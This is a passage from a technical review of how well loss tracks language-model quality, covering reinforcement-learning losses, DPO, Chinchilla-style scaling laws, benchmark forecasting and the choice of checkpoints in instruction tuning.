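OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, warns students against reading the loss as a measure of performance. An ordinary loss is an average over fixed data, but in reinforcement learning each new version of the model writes new data. After one step of training on a batch, the loss is no longer linked to performance, and it can fall to minus infinity while the model performs badly. With the simpler surrogate in the course's examples, which multiplies each advantage by a log-probability,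 this can happen when the probability of just one below-average answer is pushed towards zero, whatever the model writes instead. The figure to watch is the average reward. With checkable problems, this is the measured success rate on the training problems. With a reward model, it is only as reliable as that model's scores.

### Solutions that training may never reach

These results describe which models have a low loss, but give little indication of which of them training will find. This also limits the favourable result for cross-entropy. Saunshi and colleagues treat the language model as a black box, and say that the lack of a good theory of deep learning kept them from using the biases of architectures and training methods to prove more. Their bound is far too loose to explain how well real models perform, so the way training distributes the errors must explain much of it.

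The three-answer example shows how large the gap can be for DPO. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. Each step of gradient descent on the DPO loss then raises the preferred answer's number, lowers the rejected answer's number by the same amount, and leaves the gibberish's number unchanged. Starting from the reference, training reaches a loss of 0.659 at probabilities of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, and the gibberish becomes less likely at every step. This training can never reach Model B, even though Model B has the same loss.

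In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so a step that makes one answer less likely also changes the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues took one step on one pair, the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly moved, but an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one became more likely. Such side effects can add up over a whole dataset, and in a toy model that Rafailov and colleagues trained in 2024, probability moved to answers outside the data. The algebra shows why the loss doesn't prevent this, but it can't be used to predict how far a given language model will drift.

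## Scaling experiments in pre-training: from compute to loss to benchmark scores

Researchers cannot usefully predict from theory how far extra compute will lower a real model's loss or raise its benchmark scores, so they extrapolate from small models. These extrapolations predict loss well enough that laboratories use them to plan their most expensive training runs. How well they predict benchmark scores depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, data and models.

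### Power laws for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a power law for each resource, using runs in which the other resources were plentiful:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095},\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

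Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is compute in units of $8.64\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16 per cent, in data by 20 per cent, and in compute by 11 per cent. The law for compute assumes the best split between model size and data, and it held over eight orders of magnitude.

Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. The loss on books, Wikipedia and other text from outside the training set was higher than the loss on text like the training data by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together.

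Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, covered a higher range, with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a single formula for both resources,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. The constant $E$ estimates the entropy of the text. The other terms are penalties for having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of training data.

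To test their analysis, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

DeepMind had used about the same compute to train an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's predicted loss is $1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251$, or 1.99. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public text collection. It also answered 67.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. This pair is better evidence for the value of a low loss than most comparisons between large and small models, because the two used about the same compute and the smaller one did better. The match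 was not perfect, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and slightly changed the mix of training data.

### Why the two sets of results disagreed

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so a fixed compute budget $C$ allows a large model trained on few tokens or a small model trained on many. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, and for a tenfold increase in compute they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that it grows as $C^{0.50}$, and recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

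Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, so their short runs ended before it had come down.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. In a large model the table is a negligible share of the parameters, but in a model with about 10 million other parameters it makes up half. Pearce and Song used the later formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in the earlier study's size range, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 when they left out the embeddings. They then trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49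 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The earlier compute law also has no floor, and a power law without one must fall more slowly to fit the same points. When Pearce and Song counted all compute in the simulation, the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.178. When they removed the floor from the formula, left out the embeddings and kept the models small, the exponent was 0.069, close to the 0.057 in the original study.

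Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier result in an experiment and then corrected one feature of the set-up after another, in over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
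| Compute of the output layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and other optimiser settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the discrepancy, made little difference, and the results finally agreed without any learning-rate decay. The original warm-up was so long that small models reached their compute-optimal training length before it ended.

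The later formula had errors of its own. For a fixed budget, one can substitute $D = C/6N$ and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero, which gives the condition for the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}.$$

For Chinchilla, the left side is $0.34\times0.083$, or 0.028, and the right side is $0.28\times0.163$, or 0.046. By these constants, the model was too large and was trained on too little data, although its designers intended it to be optimal.

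Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They read 240 data points off a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula, obtaining

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The published constants give an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. With the refitted constants, both sides of the condition come to about 0.028.

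The predicted loss for Chinchilla barely changes, from 1.94 to 1.97. But the estimated entropy rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so the part of the loss that a better model could remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. So forecasts of the total loss are much more reliable than estimates of how far a model is from perfect prediction.

The formula is least accurate where model size and data are far out of balance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trace this to the addition of separate penalties, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the sum of the separate gains. Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power $k$ before adding the entropy:

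$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}.$$

On one set of 302 training runs, this reduced the average error from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent for models larger than the fitted range, and from 2.0 to 0.9 per cent for amounts of data beyond it. When both model size and data exceeded the range, the error hardly changed, from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. On a second set of runs it fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent, though that test included only three large runs.

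An error of five per cent on a loss of 2 is 0.1, which is more than the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Unbalanced models are also common. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the loss for a given training budget, and developers often train a small model on far more data because it will be cheaper to run.

### Early forecasts of benchmark scores

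OpenAI made a well-known early attempt to forecast scores as well as loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a power law fitted to smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. Before training had finished, OpenAI also forecast performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by fitting a power law to the mean logarithm of the pass rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a forecast from a thousandth of the compute.

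OpenAI sorted the benchmark's problems by difficulty and published its forecast only for the third-easiest group, where several smaller models succeeded often enough for their pass rates to be measurable. If a small model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is undefined, so the method cannot extrapolate from it. The report also includes Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge whether a bet was wise from its odds, even when the outcome suggests otherwise. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

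Meta forecast the benchmark scores of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) illustrates with ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first related training compute to the negative log-probability of the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that quantity into accuracy. Models from the previous generation, Llama 2, helped to fit the upper part of the curve. The negative log-probability is a cross-entropy, but it is measured only on the benchmark's correct answers, not on general text, so a successful forecast doesn't show that ordinary pre-training loss would also have predicted the scores.

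Du and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2024, finding that models with equal pre-training loss tend to have equal scores, even when one is larger and the other has trained on more tokens. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) review this work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and say that two other groups reported the same. If the finding holds, model size and quantity of data affect scores only through their effect on loss. Du and colleagues also argued that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold.

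Gadre and colleagues (2024) proposed a formula for the relation,

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $L$ is the validation loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants to fit. For a multiple-choice test, $b$ is close to the score from guessing and $c$ is negative. If $c$ is −2, each drop of 0.35 in the loss doubles the margin above guessing. The same improvement in loss therefore adds more to the score of a good model than to that of a poor one.

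### Tests on individual benchmarks

Lourie and colleagues separately examined each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. Only 18, or 39 per cent, fitted the formula closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, or followed no clear trend.

They also found that the relationship between loss and benchmark score can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Models trained on two web-text collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, when their loss was computed on C4. When the loss was computed on programming code, the C4 models scored better than the RedPajama models at the same loss, and even at a somewhat worse one. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text reversed which training collection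 looked better. Kaplan and colleagues had found that losses on different texts rose and fell together, but all their models had trained on the same data.

Even small experimental details affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those from a second set of models on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where the two teams gave the models different numbers of answer options, one set of models improved and then declined while the other improved steadily. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the second set showed no trend, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of losses among its models.

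Krajewski and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, but they left loss out of the forecast. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times the compute roughly halves the right-hand side. Accuracy would then rise from 6 to 25, 50, 71 and 84 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Many benchmark curves have this slow start and slow finish.

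Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any run used in the fit. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). All these runs had 20 training tokens per parameter. A version with separate terms for model size and data had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs. They argue that predicting scores from an intermediate loss, as Meta did, adds the errors of one fit to those of another.

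For tasks where a model can try several times, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar formula for the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It adds a constant for the failures that more compute would never remove. The choice of $k$ affects how predictable the curve is, and researchers have no similar setting to adjust when they measure pre-training loss.

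Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast scores on 66 tasks. They trained it on the accuracies in the first 20 per cent of a training run and the probabilities that the language model had given to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which convert the average validation loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The logistic laws had the considerable advantage of using the true loss at the point being forecast. The network did not have that loss, but it did have the early scores.

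To separate the value of early accuracies from that of the loss, Hu and colleagues trained one version of the network on those accuracies alone and another that also received the average token probability. The accuracy-only version did better on eight of the ten benchmarks they list separately. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.9 points with accuracies alone, 1.8 with the average added, and 0.5 with the individual token probabilities. The token probabilities evidently contained useful information, but averaging removed much of it. On MMLU, a logistic law given the true loss was off by 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 from always guessing the mean accuracy of the training models.

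The strongest recent evidence that loss predicts benchmark scores comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026). In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, they studied training on repeated or paraphrased documents when new text is scarce. Their models had 14 million to 600 million parameters and were trained with 30 million to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. Repeated and paraphrased tokens lowered the loss less than fresh ones, and their value declined as more were added. But all the runs fell on one curve when average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against validation loss. A model that reached a given loss through repetition scored about as well as one that reached it with fresh text.

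This is a harder test than comparing models of different sizes, because it varies how a model reaches its loss. However, Qin and colleagues used a single architecture and drew all the original documents from one collection. Small models score close to chance on many benchmarks, so for mathematics, programming and factual questions the researchers measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Their results on those questions show that loss on one kind of text predicts loss on another.

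### Why models with equal loss can score differently

Some apparent failures come from the way a benchmark counts success. Suppose that a problem requires a 20-token answer and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If each correct token has the same probability, a smooth fall in the loss produces a sudden rise in the score:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
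|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

In this simple case, the negative logarithm of the chance of success is exactly 20 times the loss per token. This helps explain why both OpenAI and Krajewski and colleagues obtained regular curves by taking logarithms. But Lourie and colleagues cite work in which some sudden improvements remained after a change of metric.

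Schaeffer and colleagues identified a different problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model scores a point when the correct option has a higher probability than each of the wrong ones, so the score also depends on how much probability each wrong option gets. Suppose the correct option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while that of the most likely wrong option rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. This loss depends only on the correct option's probability, so even a perfect forecast of it leaves accuracy uncertain.

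Averaging over tokens hides further differences. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to recover them by giving each token in a validation set its own weight. They adjusted the weights until the weighted loss predicted benchmark scores across more than 50 published models. The mean squared error was around 0.001, which means a typical forecast was off by about 3 percentage points. This suggests that the token losses contain the relevant information. However, they took the validation examples from the benchmarks themselves and fitted the weights to known scores, so the result provides little evidence about the plain average on ordinary text.

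The mix of training data also affects what a model learns for a given loss. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources, changing only the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series had different scores on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Published models with the same average loss on benchmark text also had different scores on MMLU and BBH, even after Ge and colleagues corrected for differences in tokenisation. Base models with the same loss and scores may still differ after later training.

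### Accounting for the conflicting results

Much of the conflict between Lourie and colleagues and the studies with clean curves comes from whether they plotted individual tasks or averages. Lourie and colleagues looked at tasks individually. The single curve in the data-limited experiments shows the mean of five benchmarks, and Krajewski and colleagues describe the regularity that Gadre and colleagues found as one in aggregate error. Averaging over tasks shrinks random errors, and a decline on one task can offset a rise on another.

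Averaging can't explain the good results of Krajewski and colleagues, who also forecast each benchmark separately. But they chose 12 popular benchmarks, corrected for guessing, and fitted the curves without runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues kept all 46 tasks and tested for a straight-line relation to the exponential of the loss. They counted a long flat stretch followed by a jump as a failure, whereas Krajewski and colleagues' procedure would discard most of the flat stretch. Discarding it is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how much a measurable ability will improve, but it doesn't help predict when an ability will first appear, which is one of the main reasons to want a forecast.

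Differences in training data explain why the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between C4 and RedPajama, but they don't explain the figure of 39 per cent. Lourie and colleagues report that most curves are irregular even when the training and validation text are both fixed. Their figure comes from one list of tasks, one set of models and one formula, and it could be much higher or lower with other tasks or a more flexible curve.

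The clean curves come from families of runs that share their data and training method and differ mainly in model size and number of tokens. Within such a family, compute largely determines both loss and scores, so the two would move together even if many of the improvements in prediction were irrelevant to the benchmarks. Chinchilla's win over Gopher and the experiments with repeated text are stronger evidence that loss and scores are linked, because the models reached their losses in different ways. When Hu and colleagues applied their logistic laws to model families with different data and architectures, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of a familiar kind.

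Hu and colleagues also tested whether forecasts could identify the better of two training configurations. This is closer to the choice developers face within a single model size, and to the comparisons Rafailov and colleagues made in preference optimisation. Hu and colleagues' network chose correctly 76.6 per cent of the time, a relative improvement of 20.2 per cent over the logistic laws. Those laws, which forecast from average loss, were therefore right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

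## Controlled experiments in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, but the loss tracks performance less reliably. When researchers vary the model size, the amount of data or the learning rate, runs with a lower validation loss usually produce better answers, at least on tasks with a narrow range of acceptable answers. But when they train one model for several epochs, or passes through the training data, the validation loss often starts to rise after the first or second epoch while the answers keep improving.

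### A scaling law for fine-tuning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on three tasks: translation from English to German, translation from English to Chinese, and summarising news articles in four languages. They fitted the formula

$$L(X, D_f) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}\,D_f^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $X$ is another factor, such as the number of parameters or the amount of pre-training data. The constants $A$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ depend on the task and the method of fine-tuning.

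Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pre-training adds the penalties for model size and data, whereas this one multiplies them. Doubling the number of examples therefore removes the same percentage of the reducible loss (the part above $E$) whatever the model's size. Zhang and colleagues tried both forms, and the multiplicative one predicted held-out runs slightly better on average.

For translation into German with all parameters trained, the constants are $A = 120{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.52$ for model size, $\beta = 0.15$ for the number of examples and $E = 0.75$ for the irreducible loss. With 4.5 million examples, the formula gives a loss of 1.00 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 16 billion. The paper calls the loss perplexity, but perplexity can't be below 1, so it must be the cross-entropy. Doubling the model's size removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss, and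 doubling the number of examples removes 10 per cent. For summarisation, they remove 15 and 6 per cent.

They also scored the translations with BLEURT, a trained metric of translation quality, and the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping wording. They calculated 24 correlations between perplexity and these scores, one for each combination of task, method and factor varied. Of these, 22 were −0.79 or stronger, so lower perplexity went with better output. The clearest exception was translation into German with all parameters trained, where the correlation across model sizes was only −0.18.

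Two features of the experiment made a strong correlation more likely. Both metrics score the output by its similarity to a reference answer, which is the same kind of text used to calculate the loss. Zhang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the lowest perplexity from each run, so their results can't show whether a later checkpoint with a higher perplexity would have translated better. They caution that translation and summarisation are "closed generation tasks" and leave more creative tasks for future work.

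Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, fitted a similar law to fine-tuning on 100,000 to 500,000 mathematics problems. The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.22 and 0.27. For performance, they fitted accuracy on classification tasks directly to compute, citing earlier work that preferred accuracy to loss for studying how fine-tuning scales. Their results support the view that loss is predictable, but they did not test whether it tracks accuracy.

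### Ranking runs by validation loss

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the AI company Baseten, report the most direct test in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used four anonymised customer datasets, labelled support, leasing, docs and security. The tasks ranged from following instructions in support conversations to reporting security findings. Baseten and the customer had built an automatic evaluation for each dataset.

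The researchers graded 224 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each had trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch. Some runs updated all parameters, while others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Within each combination of model, dataset and method, the runs differed only in learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update). Every model then answered 200 held-out prompts, and the researchers compared its graded score with its loss on the recorded answers to those prompts. They excluded four runs whose output did not end.

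Lower loss went with higher scores for both models and both methods. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if a lower loss always meant a higher score, ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. Within individual datasets, the correlation was negative for 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset. The other two combinations each had eight runs with very similar losses.

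This is good evidence that loss can help developers choose between training runs of a single model. But the stronger correlations are probably partly due to failed runs, because the LoRA learning rates differed by a factor of 100 and the highest made training unstable. Ranking by loss would be less reliable among well-tuned runs, whose losses are closer together.

The datasets also suited the test, because a model had drafted each training answer and revised it until it passed the customer's evaluation. The same evaluation later graded the fine-tuned models, so those that imitated the data closely were imitating answers that had already passed. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are not independent of the training data. A model that closely imitated human-written answers of uneven quality might earn a lower grade.

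The ranking did not carry over from one model family to another. Among nine base models, lower loss went with higher scores within the Qwen family and within the Llama family, but the correlation across all nine was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size and still scored lower. The families also use different tokenisers, so their losses per token were not strictly comparable.

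### Flatness as an alternative measure

O'Neill and colleagues also tested a proposed explanation for why models with the same loss can perform differently. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had argued that models perform better after pre-training if they reach a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. One measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian matrix, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. Calculating it directly is infeasible for a large model, but for a model that fits its data well,

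$$\operatorname{Tr}\nabla_\theta^2 L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right\|^2\right],$$

where the tokens $x_t$ are drawn from the model's own predictions. The right-hand side needs only gradients, which training computes anyway. The researchers estimated it from 64 samples per model. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

Among the nine base models, the trace correlated much more strongly with graded quality than the loss did (−0.90), but larger models had smaller traces, and the correlation shrank to about −0.15 after the researchers controlled for size. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, the trace was worse than the loss for ranking quality in every group, and in one group flatter models did worse. The researchers concluded that flatness added no reliable information to the loss.

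Flatness may still have a small effect when losses are nearly equal. In pairs of runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01, the flatter model scored higher 57 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Flatness was more closely related to how well a model kept its general abilities. When the researchers compared the optimisers AdamW and Muon on each dataset, Muon reached a flatter minimum every time. Its models also scored higher on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions with checkable requirements, while scores on the customer tasks were about equal.

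### Training for more epochs

Among checkpoints from different epochs, the one with the lowest validation loss is often not the best. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised InstructGPT models for 16 epochs on mostly open-ended prompts. Judging by validation loss, the models began to overfit after the first epoch, but further epochs raised both reward-model scores and human ratings. They therefore selected the final supervised model by reward-model score.

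In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with far less data. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully selected examples, including forum answers, how-to articles and answers they had written themselves. As training continued, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher marks for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters behaved similarly. The team chose checkpoints by hand, between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

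The LIMA comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the held-out text came from Stack Exchange, while the test prompts were taken from Reddit or written by the researchers. A model could become worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers just by adopting the style of an assistant. InstructGPT's validation data came from the same sources as its training data, but from different users.

Choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss can yield a much weaker model. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained for 15 epochs on 4,000 examples. The checkpoint from epoch 11 won most often on 100 held-out prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, was 29.8 per cent after correcting for answer length, compared with 16.5 per cent for the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

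Validation loss and success rate can diverge even when final answers are short. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports on agents trained to imitate a stronger model's steps on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In 10 of 11 runs, the first epoch had the lowest validation loss, while the best success rate always came in the third epoch or later. The answer may be a single name, but an agent can search for it in many ways.

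Selecting checkpoints by validation loss seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint in 60 runs on mathematics problems. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint. In 12 further runs on commonsense questions, it was 1.0 point less accurate. Selecting the checkpoint that answered the most validation questions correctly had no clear advantage over keeping the last one. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points, so the choice made only a modest difference.

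The customer datasets that gave good rankings after one epoch show the same divergence between validation loss and graded scores when training lasts longer. O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose in every case, by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks, while graded scores held steady or improved through the eighth epoch.

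Longer training still weakened the general ability to follow instructions, which those scores did not capture. One model trained on the support data fell from 0.73 on IFEval after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. A developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have kept more of this ability, but loss does not reliably measure it either. In another pair of eight-epoch runs, the one with a constant learning rate had a validation loss of 0.13 and an IFEval score of 0.15, while the one with a falling rate had a loss of 0.14 and a score of 0.39. The constant-rate run was also worse at the customer task, despite its lower loss.

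### Why the loss can rise while answers improve

A prompt such as "How can I sleep better?" has many good answers, but a validation set usually contains only one. A model can give that answer a low probability because the model makes mistakes, or because it gives another good answer a much higher probability.

Suppose that there are two equally good answers, A and B, and that the people who write the validation set choose each half the time. After one epoch, a model gives each answer a probability of 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over bad answers. After eight epochs, it has almost stopped giving bad answers but strongly prefers A:

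| Model | A | B | Bad answers | Expected loss per answer | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one epoch | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 80% |
| After eight epochs | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.64 | 98% |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |

The later model's loss is 0.06 when the recorded answer is A and 3.22 when it is B, an average of 1.64. A user doesn't mind which answer appears, so the later model is better despite its higher loss.

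This doesn't contradict the guarantee that a model with an excess loss of $\epsilon$ gives a good answer with probability at least $e^{-\epsilon}$. The guarantee limits how often a model with a low loss gives bad answers, but a model with a high loss can still give good ones. The earlier model's excess loss of 0.22 guarantees good answers at least 80 per cent of the time, which is exactly what it achieves. The later model's excess loss of 0.95 guarantees only 39 per cent, but it achieves 98 per cent.

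Repeated epochs encourage this kind of confidence. In the first epoch the examples are new, so the model improves its predictions mostly by learning what good answers have in common. In later epochs it can lower the training loss further by becoming nearly certain of the recorded wording. If that certainty carries over to new prompts, the model will strongly favour one opening phrase or one order of points. The validation loss then rises wherever the recorded answer differs, which happens at many points in a long answer.

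Overconfidence can also raise the loss when only one answer is right. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 each time. Its loss is 0.61. If further training raises that probability to 0.99 without changing any answers, the loss rises to 1.39 while accuracy stays at 70 per cent. This helps explain how mathematics models can keep their accuracy while their validation loss gets worse. For a written solution, alternative wordings add to the effect, because the loss covers the whole response and the benchmark checks only the final answer.

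These examples show that the explanation is possible and fits the results. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how their models divided probability among alternative good answers, so their papers don't establish how much of the rise in loss this explanation accounts for.

### Choosing what to train on

Researchers have also used loss to try to predict which dataset will improve a model most. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,070 fine-tuning experiments with 12 base models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten datasets covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language tasks, and tested the resulting models on 12 benchmarks.

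Of the data properties, the base model's perplexity on the dataset before fine-tuning best predicted the gains. Lower perplexity went with larger gains in many of the models and tasks. The average length of the examples was only modestly related to the gains, and semantic similarity between the training data and the benchmark was hardly related to them, with a correlation of 0.11. Weight changes in the middle layers correlated with gains more strongly than changes elsewhere in the network.

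This perplexity measures how familiar the training data was to the model before fine-tuning. It differs from the fine-tuned model's validation loss, and it helps compare datasets rather than finished models. Harada and colleagues suggest that familiar data works better because the model has less to learn or unlearn. With only ten datasets, the apparent benefit could also come from another difference that correlates with perplexity. Three of the datasets came from FLAN, a collection that includes yes-or-no and trivia questions, and training on FLAN lowered scores on most benchmarks. Training on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT, generally raised them.

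The evidence on the amount of data is mixed too. For three base models, Harada and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000. When Zhou and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, the marks ChatGPT gave the models' responses stayed about the same. More varied prompts and better training answers did raise the marks. If the validation loss fell with extra data in these runs, as the fine-tuning law would predict, the lower loss brought little benefit.

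Fresh examples lowered the loss on the customer datasets. O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, which reduced the validation loss by about 20 per cent on the leasing data and 8 per cent on the security data. The percentages were similar for models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, as a multiplicative law implies. They also compared one or more passes through 10,000 examples with twice as many passes through 5,000. The larger dataset gave a lower loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average.

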